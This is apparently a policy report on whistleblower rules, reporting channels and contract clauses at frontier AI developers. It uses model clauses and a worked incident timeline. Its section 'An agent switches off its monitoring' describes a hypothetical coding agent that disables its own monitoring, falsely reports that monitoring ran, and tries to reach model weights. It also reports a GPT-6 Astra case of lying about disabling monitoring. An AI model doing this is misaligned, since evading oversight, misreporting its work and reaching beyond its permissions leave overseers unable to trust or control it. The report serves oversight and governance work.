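> You have the same rights to report as our employees. You may report to us, your own employer or an authority, in any order. We will not end your contract, refuse to renew it or stop doing business with your employer because of a report made in good faith. If we break this promise, we will pay your losses and reasonable legal fees.

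The promise to pay legal fees is important in short contracts because a lawsuit could easily cost more than the lost pay. A biologist who earns $20,000 a month and is dismissed with a month left, for example, has lost only $20,000.

The promise not to drop the contractor's employer protects outside testing firms. Without it, a firm that depends on one large client has a stronger reason to keep its staff quiet.

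Under OpenAI's policy, which covers contractors, their own employer's code may apply in addition to OpenAI's policies or instead of them. A worker placed by an agency may therefore have two sets of rules and no clear way to tell which protects her. The contract between the agency and the AI company should state that the more protective rule applies.

### A clause for third-party evaluators

No American whistleblower law clearly protects an employee who talks to METR or another private evaluator, so her permission has to come from the company. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October 2026 that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers that month, employees were unsure what they could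 share in such work.

OpenAI's January policy gave staff only partial guidance. It lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct, which may support the company's objection to Signal. But the policy does not name the approved channels or specify what an employee assigned to an evaluator may discuss. A clause could do both by referring to a schedule, a list attached to the contract:

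> You may discuss our models, tests and incidents with the evaluators named in the schedule, using the channels listed there. You may raise a safety concern with them even if your manager disagrees with it. You must not give them model weights, passwords, customers' personal data or unreleased model designs unless the schedule allows it. You may always explain how a design affects our ability to monitor or control a model, without revealing how the design works. If you are unsure, you should ask the evaluation lead, who will answer in writing within two working days. We will not discipline you for an honest mistake about these limits. If we think you broke them, we will tell you in writing what you shared and when, and consider your answer before we decide what to do.

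The sentence on monitoring addresses a conflict. A developer may reasonably want to hide an unreleased model's design from competitors, but that design may also be the source of the danger. Under this clause, a researcher could tell an evaluator that staff can no longer read most of a model's reasoning, but she could not explain the technical change that caused this unless the schedule allowed it. Some evaluators would need more than that to test her claim, so the company might let a few named specialists see the design under stricter security.

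The company should be able to remove an evaluator from the schedule, but only by written notice and only for future conversations. Otherwise it could punish an employee for a discussion it had already approved.

The company's permission does not make the conversation a protected report or prevent the evaluator from repeating what the employee said. The evaluator's contract should therefore require it to keep the employee's name confidential but leave the evaluator free to report dangers to the authorities.

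### The arbitration clause

Many employers require staff to settle disputes before a private arbitrator and keep the whole process secret. Ralphs, a supermarket company, told employees to keep the "existence, content, and outcome" of any arbitration confidential. On 10 August 2026 the NLRB upheld most of that clause because federal arbitration law protects the confidentiality of the proceedings, as National Law Review's *NLRB Upholds Confidentiality Provision in Arbitration Agreement in Part* explains. But the board rejected the ban on revealing that an arbitration had taken place, calling it a "perpetual gag order".

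The board also accepted a requirement to arbitrate "any and all" employment disputes, because the policy prominently stated that employees could still file charges with the agency. An employer should therefore put this notice next to the duty to arbitrate. National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* traces the dispute to a lawsuit that a security guard filed in 2009, so an employee with an unlawful clause may wait many years for the board to correct it.

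A clearer version for an AI company would be:

> We will settle ordinary employment disputes by arbitration. If you claim that we punished you for raising a safety concern, you may choose to go to court instead. Arbitration does not stop you from contacting a government agency, helping with its investigation or receiving a reward. You may tell anyone that a dispute exists.

SB 53 permits compulsory arbitration, so in California, letting employees choose court over arbitration is good practice rather than a legal requirement. In the EU, an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute cannot limit rights under the whistleblower directive. Courts can seal documents that contain trade secrets, which may ease a company's concerns about a public trial.

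### The separation agreement

A state law and a set of NLRB rules affect what a California company can put in a separation agreement. The state law also protects managers. The NLRB may soon abandon its rules.

#### California Government Code section 12964.5

*California § 12964.5* (Counsel Stack) forbids separation terms that stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. If a non-disparagement clause or similar term restricts what she can say about working conditions, the agreement must state, in substantially the statute's own words, that it does not stop her from disclosing such acts. Courts cannot enforce a term that breaks these rules.

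The employer must also tell her that she has a right to consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to consult one. She may sign sooner, but the employer may not pressure her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to those who sign quickly. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 might have met this minimum, since seven days usually include five business days.

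The section lets employers ask for a general release of claims, keep the amount of severance pay secret, and protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve unlawful acts. It does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a discrimination or harassment claim that the employee has already filed, even if only through the company's internal process. It also does not clearly protect a former employee who publicly describes a dangerous but lawful model, because the section concerns unlawful acts in the workplace.

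#### Severance terms under federal labour law

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB ruled that an employer breaks the law by offering a severance agreement with overbroad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, even if the employee never signs it and the employer never enforces it (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The hospital asked departing staff never to make statements that could "disparage or harm the image of Employer", according to Sidley's *U.S. Employers Need to Reconsider Use of Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions* (2023).

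The rule protects non-supervisory employees who discuss their pay and working conditions or act together over them. A research manager with authority over staff would probably fall outside it. An engineer who warned only that a model endangered the public might also fall outside it, because that is not obviously a complaint about working conditions.

The board applied the rule again on 7 April 2026 to Prime Communications, a telecom retailer. The company's agreements contained a non-disparagement term meant to be "as broad as possible" and barred departing staff from discussing the agreement or contacting other employees, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports that two board members said they applied the rule only because it was precedent and were open to reconsidering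 it. By tradition, the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent.

A third Republican member, James Macy, joined in August. Nine days later the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* among the precedents she wanted the board to overturn. She had already asked it to do so in a case involving Valley Radiology, according to National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. An administrative law judge had ruled against that employer in March for offering similar terms, according to CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026).

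Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) noted on 19 November that precedents the board had not yet overruled remained binding. *McLaren Macomb* appears to have still been binding in early December. It already protected employees less in practice, because the general counsel can decline to prosecute a complaint and nobody can appeal that decision. An AI company rewriting its agreements should not assume the rule will disappear, though its employees should not rely on it for protection. Section 12964.5 applies in California whatever the board decides.

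#### Statements that the employee knows of no violations

Companies often ask departing staff to confirm that they know of no violations and have filed no complaints. An employee who has secretly reported to a regulator must then lie, reveal her report or refuse to sign. If she lies, the company's lawyers can later use the signed statement to attack her credibility.

Section 12964.5 prohibits one version of this by barring employers from making a job, raise or bonus conditional on a statement that the employee has no claim under the state's employment discrimination law. The ban does not cover separation agreements or statements about AI safety, but other rules may apply. In 2023 the SEC fined CBRE, a property services company, $375,000 for requiring employees to state in separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with a federal agency.

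A company has a good reason to ask employees about safety problems before they leave, but it can ask without tying their pay to their answers.

#### A clause before and after

A restrictive separation clause might combine many of these faults:

> In return for keeping your vested equity, you release all claims against the Company. You confirm that you know of no violation of law and have made no complaint to any agency. You will not disparage the Company or reveal the existence or terms of this agreement. You will notify the Legal Department before speaking to any government body, and you give up any money an agency awards you. If you break these promises, you will return your equity. This offer expires in 48 hours.

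A sound replacement separates the payment from the employee's right to speak:

> 1. You keep your vested equity whether or not you sign. If you sign, we will also pay you the amount in the attached schedule, which we do not otherwise owe you.
> 2. You give up your existing legal claims against us, except claims that the law does not let you waive and claims that we punished you for raising a safety concern.
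> 3. You may criticise us. This agreement does not stop you from disclosing unlawful acts at work, including harassment, discrimination and anything else you have reason to think is illegal.
> 4. You may tell anyone anything about this agreement except the amount we paid you.
> 5. You may report violations and dangers to any authority without telling us before or afterwards, and you may keep any reward.
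> 6. You must continue to protect our trade secrets, including model weights, unreleased designs and technical details that could help someone attack a system or build a weapon. This duty does not limit your reports under point 5.
> 7. If you report a serious incident to an authority and hear of no action within 90 days, you may say publicly that it happened and whom it harmed, but you may not reveal the technical method.
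> 8. We would like to hear about any safety concern before you leave, but your payment does not depend on telling us.
> 9. You have the right to consult a lawyer. You have 21 days to decide, and we will not change the offer during that time.

California law requires point 3's right to disclose unlawful acts and point 9's notice about a lawyer. It also requires much of point 5, but not for every danger or foreign authority. The SEC's rule prohibits agreements that make employees waive its rewards. A lawyer may prefer to copy the statute's sentence into point 3, because the law allows little variation. The 21 days exceed California's minimum, but federal law already requires at least that long when an employee aged 40 or over gives up age discrimination claims.

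The remaining terms are mostly good practice. An employer may lawfully ask for a wider release, and section 12964.5 does not prohibit every non-disparagement clause. A company that drops the clause loses some control over criticism, but outsiders can more easily interpret its former employees' silence.

Companies are most likely to resist point 7. It is based on the reasoning in the EU directive, which sometimes protects public disclosure after an authority fails to act in time. An authority may be investigating in secret, so silence after 90 days does not prove inaction. The clause limits the harm from a mistake by keeping the method confidential. A company that finds the clause too broad could require the employee to ask the authority once more and wait another 30 days.

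### Correcting old contracts

New templates do not release people from agreements they have already signed. SB 53 makes some of the old terms unenforceable but does not require a company to write to everyone who signed them, so a former employee who doesn't know this may stay silent for years.

California has required employers to send this kind of letter about another unlawful restriction, the non-compete clause. They had until 14 February 2024 to tell current and many former employees individually, by post and email, that the non-compete clauses in their contracts were void. No equivalent duty covers clauses that restrict safety reports, but AI companies could notify current and former staff the same way. They should also publish the letter, since some former staff will have changed their addresses.

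OpenAI's release emails in 2024 left some recipients unsure of what they could say. A release should instead identify the document and end the restrictions permanently:

> You signed an agreement with us on [date]. We permanently release you from its clauses on non-disparagement, keeping the agreement secret, and notifying us before you contact an authority. We also withdraw any waiver of government rewards. You may tell anyone about the agreement and this letter. Your vested equity and your right to take part in future sales do not depend on what you say about us. You do not have to do anything in return. This letter binds the company and its successors.

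An officer with authority to bind the company should sign the waiver. A company can usually give up its rights without the other side's signature, but some contracts allow changes only in a document that both sides sign. The company should therefore include a copy that the former employee can sign and return if she wants extra certainty.

Even when a non-disparagement agreement is mutual, the company can release the former employee from her promise and remain bound by its own. If it also revises her confidentiality duties, the revised agreement must include the federal notice on trade secrets, even if she signed the original before May 2016.

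## The internal reporting channel at the end of 2026: from first report to the board

Even when an engineer's contract leaves her free to report an incident, someone at her company still has to receive the report, understand it and have the power to act on it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel but leaves most of its design to them.

### Ten steps from report to follow-up

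No single statute requires every step in the table. The suggested deadlines are mostly shorter than the legal ones, so a company that misses a suggested deadline can still meet the legal one.

| Step | Who acts | By when | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Any manager, the compliance team or an outside anonymous line | Same day | A manager decides alone not to record an incident |
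| First reply | Case handler | One business day | The reporter has no proof that she reported, and nobody can ask her questions |
| Conflict check | Head of the channel, or a director if the report concerns that person or an executive | Before anyone else reads the report | People with a stake in the outcome control the case |
| Preservation of logs | Security engineer outside the affected team | 24 hours | A person or an automatic clean-up deletes the evidence |
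| Technical triage | Two specialists who did not work on the model or its launch | Two business days | Staff without expertise close a dangerous case |
| Decision on notifying an authority | General counsel and head of safety | Three days, or at once if lives are at risk | The company misses a legal deadline |
| Investigation | Investigator outside the reporter's management | First findings in 30 days | The company repairs one fault and misses its cause |
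| Feedback | Case handler | After triage, then monthly | The reporter concludes that nobody acted |
| Board report | Head of the channel, directly to a board committee | One week for grave cases, otherwise quarterly | Executives filter out bad news |
| Retaliation check | Someone outside the reporter's management | After 3, 6 and 12 months | A delayed punishment goes unnoticed |

Most people will tell their manager first. OpenAI advises staff that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", and expects managers to escalate problems promptly. This works for most technical arguments, but a concern raised in a meeting has no case number and therefore no deadline. Managers should file a report whenever an employee describes an incident that has already happened, even if the employee doesn't call it one.

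OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. An anonymous inbox helps by letting the case handler ask which system was involved and when. The first reply should include a dated receipt, because an employee who later sues for retaliation has to show that she reported, which is hard if she never gave her name.

The channel should accept warnings about possible incidents as well as reports of actual ones. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting people who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident, even when they raise the warning inside the company. A company can promise to protect them itself.

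Preserving logs comes before triage because many systems overwrite old records automatically. If the report concerns an AI agent, a copy of the logs must also be stored where the company's agents cannot alter it. The specialists who then examine the report need authority to pause the agent for a few days without a manager's consent, because otherwise they can only put their concerns in writing while it keeps running.

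CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers on SB 53, recommends keeping detailed records of complaints, investigations and remedies, partly because a company will need them if someone alleges retaliation. It also recommends preserving legal privilege, which the company could later use to withhold documents from the reporter. The case handler should therefore keep a plain record of dates, evidence and decisions, separate from any legal advice.

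OpenAI checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, which is probably too early to catch a poor annual review or a small bonus. The company can ask an anonymous reporter about retaliation through the inbox. It can also compare the pay, reviews and departures of everyone who had access to the evidence with those of similar colleagues elsewhere.

### Who should own the channel

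The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question about who has primary responsibility for a company's whistleblowing function. One possible answer combines compliance and legal, although the two departments have different duties.

Company lawyers know the notification deadlines, and managers may speak more frankly to them because the conversation is likely to be privileged. But their client is the company, so an employee who mistakes the company's lawyer for her own may reveal more than she should. The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers who receive complaints "are not obligated to report those complaints to the government".

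A compliance team can follow cases and deadlines full time, and its success depends less on product launches than an engineering team's does. OpenAI uses this model and designates Compliance as the "impartial function" that EU law requires. The team's independence depends on who hires the head of compliance, sets her bonus and can dismiss her. OpenAI does not explain these arrangements in its policy. Compliance staff also need specialists to interpret technical evidence.

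A board committee can overrule the chief executive and postpone a launch, but directors work part-time, meet infrequently and get most of their information from managers. If the committee received every minor workplace complaint, it would have little time left for reports about dangerous models.

An outside ombudsperson, an independent person the company pays to receive complaints, can store the reporter's name where no executive can see it. She cannot preserve logs or stop a test unless her contract gives her that power, and she may soften her findings to keep the work. In California, SB 53 protects reports only to certain recipients, and outside contractors are not among them. The company should therefore authorise her to pass each report, without the name, to a covered employee who can investigate it. It should also agree in writing that telling the ombudsperson counts as telling that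 employee.

In the strongest arrangement, the board committee owns the channel and compliance runs it day to day. The committee appoints the head of the channel, sets her pay and must approve her dismissal. An ombudsperson receives anonymous reports, while company lawyers advise on notification but cannot close a case. No published study appears to compare these arrangements at AI companies, so the argument for this one rests on incentives.

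### An agent switches off its monitoring

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco maintains the AI agents that write code for the company's researchers. On Tuesday 1 December 2026, she finds that an agent stopped the program that records its actions while doing a routine task, speeding up a data pipeline. The program was off for 40 minutes, but the agent wrote in its summary that monitoring had run throughout. The company plans to release the underlying model on 17 December.

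OpenAI has disclosed two similar cases. In one, according to The Hans India, GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about having disabled monitoring.

**Tuesday 1 December.** The engineer reports the run through the anonymous line, using her own phone. The head of agent infrastructure would normally review such a report, but he approved the agent's permissions, so the conflict check excludes him. By evening a security engineer has copied a month of logs from every agent with the same permissions. Copying all of these logs may reveal other cases and avoids pointing to the one run that the reporter saw.

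On **Wednesday 2 December**, two specialists pause the agents and compare the facts with SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody is hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. The agent was doing real work, not taking a test designed to provoke deception. Its false summary may have been an attempt to deceive the company or standard text that the agent added to every summary. The specialists also need to know whether the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which depends on what the agent did in those 40 minutes.

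**Friday 4 December.** The agent tried and failed to open the storage system for model weights, according to network records it could not alter. It had also removed the standard text from its summary and written a false statement. The head of safety thinks the incident qualifies, but the general counsel doubts that anyone could connect it to a risk of more than 50 deaths. The company's rule is to notify when the two disagree. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and may cause embarrassment, whereas failing to make a required report can cost up to $1 million.

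**Tuesday 8 December.** The company reports the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES). CEB's guide says developers should send these reports to the attorney general, but the text of the Act, as AGORA reproduces it, names OES as the recipient. The case handler tells the engineer through the inbox that the company has filed the report, and when.

**Thursday 10 December.** The investigator interviews all eleven people who work on the agents and asks each the same questions. She finds that two engineers had noticed shorter gaps in monitoring in November and assumed they were software faults.

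**Monday 14 December.** The board's safety committee hears from the specialists directly and reads an objection from the head of agent infrastructure, who thinks one failed attempt does not justify a delay. The committee postpones the release until monitoring runs on a system the agents cannot reach and until an outside assessor has tried to defeat that monitoring. It records its reasons, and the engineer receives a summary the next day.

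#### When the legal clocks start

The company has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but SB 53 does not define discovery. A company might argue that it discovered the incident on 4 December, when the specialists established what the agent had done, which would make the deadline 19 December. On the cautious reading, the 15 days run from the engineer's report on 1 December and end on 16 December. If they ran only from the end of the company's own investigation, the company could postpone the deadline indefinitely by investigating slowly.

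The 24-hour deadline did not apply, because nobody was in imminent danger. If the specialists had found on Friday that the agent had copied itself to a hospital's network and was disrupting equipment there, the company would have had until Saturday to alert a suitable authority.

California left the 72-hour reporting window in the vetoed SB 1047 out of SB 53, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). New York's 72-hour limit takes effect in January 2027. A company that operates in both states would do best to make its first notification decision within three days everywhere.

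#### If the company stays silent

The engineer does not have to wait for any of these dates. If section 1107.1 covers her and her concern, she can go to the attorney general on the first day. A 40-minute gap in monitoring might not give her reasonable cause on its own, but the attempt to reach the weights would help establish it.

From 17 December, she could instead report that the company had missed the 15-day deadline, if she reasonably believed that the incident qualified and that nobody had reported it. Any colleague who knew the facts could do the same under section 1102.5, and either of them could report to OES. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies therefore have a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, because employees who don't know may contact the attorney general unnecessarily.

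If she had heard nothing by early January, the company would also have failed to give her the monthly update required for covered employees. That would be a separate breach of state law, which she could report without proving how dangerous the agent was. In the meantime, she should keep her receipt and speak to her own lawyer. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

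At some companies, the engineer could also speak to an outside assessor. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. One claim it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a report like hers would be directly relevant.

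Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. An employee therefore cannot count on an assessor to make her concern public. She also cannot count on California law to protect the conversation.

### Anonymity when only eleven people could know

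The engineer's anonymity is weak even if the reporting line works perfectly, because eleven people work on the agents and perhaps four of them looked at the logs that week. Her manager could have a one-in-four chance of guessing who made the report, even without considering anyone's personality.

Opening the channel to all staff and contractors makes it harder to guess who filed a report. If only 30 covered employees can use it, every report comes from one of those 30. The Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can most likely use SB 53's channel to report violations of law, but only covered employees have a right to use it to report catastrophic dangers. A company that accepts every kind of report from everyone doesn't need to determine who is covered. If it admits contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect, it should promise in their contracts not to retaliate against them for reporting.

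A wider channel cannot hide what the report reveals about its author. The case handler can help by ordering a routine check of all the agents' monitoring and letting the specialists work from its results, so that most of them never see what the engineer wrote. A colleague in another department could also file the report for her, although one more person would then know that she was the source.

Only a short list of named people should be able to open the case file, and the system should log each access. The company's AI tools must not have access to the file. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. A similar tool with access to case files could reveal who made a report to anyone who asked the right question. An AI agent under investigation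 might also read the report about itself.

The written ban on identifying reporters should list the methods it forbids, such as comparing writing styles, checking who opened a log, searching device records or asking a language model to guess the author. An exception could cover an immediate threat to life, provided a director approves and the reporter is told as soon as it is safe. The company can discipline someone for breaking this rule even if no retaliation follows, which is much easier than proving a retaliatory motive later.

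Some employees would be safer giving their name only to the ombudsperson than reporting anonymously. If managers correctly guess who sent an anonymous report and then block her promotion, they can claim they never knew the report was hers. The ombudsperson's sealed, dated record would at least prove that she wrote it. Employees should have this choice explained to them before they start writing.

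### Leak investigations of people who have raised concerns

AI companies face real threats from spies and thieves. The engineer whom prosecutors accuse of misusing the AI tool is also charged with hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News reports that his arrest was announced on 13 October, almost two weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. It also reports that in August one OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of his division's engineers to improve security.

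Leak investigators use access logs, messages and phones, which could also expose a whistleblower. In September, OpenAI's security team asked three outspoken researchers to unlock their personal phones, Hindustan Times reported. One of them, Mikita Balesni, later wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, an independent approval step could still have helped by making tired people explain their evidence to someone who was not under the same pressure.

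All requests to investigate a named employee for leaking should go to the same person, whether or not the employee has raised a safety concern. If only cases against employees who had raised a concern needed special approval, the security team would learn that a suspect had raised one when the case was sent for approval. The best choice of approver is an independent director on the board's safety committee, advised by an outside lawyer who can check the ombudsperson's records without disclosing what she finds. The chief executive, the head of security and anyone whose decisions the suspect has criticised should not approve such a request.

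Before approving an investigation, the director should ask:

- what evidence points to this person, and whether it predates any concern she raised;
- how many others had the same information, and whether investigators are treating them alike;
- which dates, accounts and contacts the search needs to cover;
- how investigators will avoid reading messages to lawyers, authorities and the reporting channel.

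The company must still be able to act quickly. If someone appears to be copying model weights, security staff should cut off her access immediately and tell the director within 24 hours. They should not search her personal phone or dismiss her before the director has reviewed the case. Until then, the company should keep paying her and let her equity vest.

An employee who stole information could file a safety report to protect herself, but the procedure would give her little protection, because the director would still approve an investigation backed by good evidence. Before any dismissal, the suspect should receive a written account of what she allegedly shared, with whom and when, and a chance to answer. The three OpenAI researchers say they never received such an account. A written exchange before their dismissal would have given both sides a record to rely on instead of memory.

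### Training

CEB says SB 53 requires large frontier developers to train employees. The Act requires notices to covered employees but does not mention training. CEB's practical advice is still sound. It recommends teaching people who develop AI the signs of catastrophic risk and the criteria for a reportable incident, and having trained staff monitor the channel.

Managers need training most, because they hear many concerns first. They should practise a short conversation in which they thank the employee, write down the facts, avoid asking who else knows, and pass on the report the same day. Everyone should take the basic course, because if only volunteers attend, managers may treat the attendance list as a list of likely whistleblowers.

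Twice a year, the company can send invented reports through each route without warning the people who handle them. If a manager does nothing with one for a week, the company can find the weakness before he has to handle a real report. The board committee should approve these tests and tell staff that they happen. It should also make sure that nobody closes a real report because they assume it is a test.

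### Figures that expose nobody

Anthropic has promised to check compliance with its reporting policy, but AIWI had no details of what it measures. A company could publish these figures once a year:

- the number of reports, and how many reached the board committee;
- the typical time to a first reply, to triage and to a final answer;
- how many reports led to a repair, a delayed launch or a notice to an authority;
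- complaints of retaliation, and how many the company upheld;
- the share of staff who know how to report and say they would trust the channel;
- the share of reporters who still work there a year later, compared with similar colleagues.

Statistics about a small group can identify people in it. If three employees raised safety concerns and one left, publishing a retention rate of 67% for that group could help colleagues identify the one who left. The company should combine several years or merge categories until each figure covers at least ten people.

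If a company withholds a small figure, readers may still be able to calculate it from the others. Suppose a company received 33 reports, of which 18 concerned workplace conduct, 12 concerned security and 3 concerned AI safety. If it published the total and the first two figures, anyone could work out the third by subtraction. It could instead combine the last two categories and publish a count of 18 for conduct and 15 for security or AI safety. An outside auditor could check the published figures against the full data.

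### Where a smaller developer should start

A frontier developer with 60 employees and $40 million in revenue cannot build all of this at once. ZwillGen advises every frontier developer to set up an anonymous channel, but the Act requires only large developers to have one. The Act's rules on incident reports, notices and contracts still apply to the smaller company. The company could adapt ISO 37002, an international standard for internal whistleblowing systems that AIWI mentions.

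A sensible order would be:

1. **Contracts and promises.** Remove terms that block reports, forbid retaliation and attempts to identify reporters, and send the required notices. A hotline would put employees at risk if the company opened it before protecting them.
2. **Log preservation.** Store copies of important logs where neither the team nor its agents can change them. Later improvements cannot recover evidence that has already gone.
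3. **Two recipients.** Name one senior employee and one independent director, so that nobody has to report a person to himself. Give both a one-page guide to the legal deadlines.
4. **An outside line.** Hire an ombudsperson or hotline firm for a few hours a month. In a company this small, an employee may trust a stranger more than a colleague who sits nearby.
5. **Independent specialists.** Arrange confidential access to two outside experts, because almost everyone inside will have worked on the model.
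6. **Training and practice reports.** Start with the managers, who may have no experience of handling a complaint.
7. **Published figures.** Begin with response times and staff survey results, and leave out the number of reports until it is large enough to hide individuals.

The company could finish the first three steps within a month at little cost. It should adopt the rule on leak investigations in the same month, since it may need that rule before any other part of the channel is in place.
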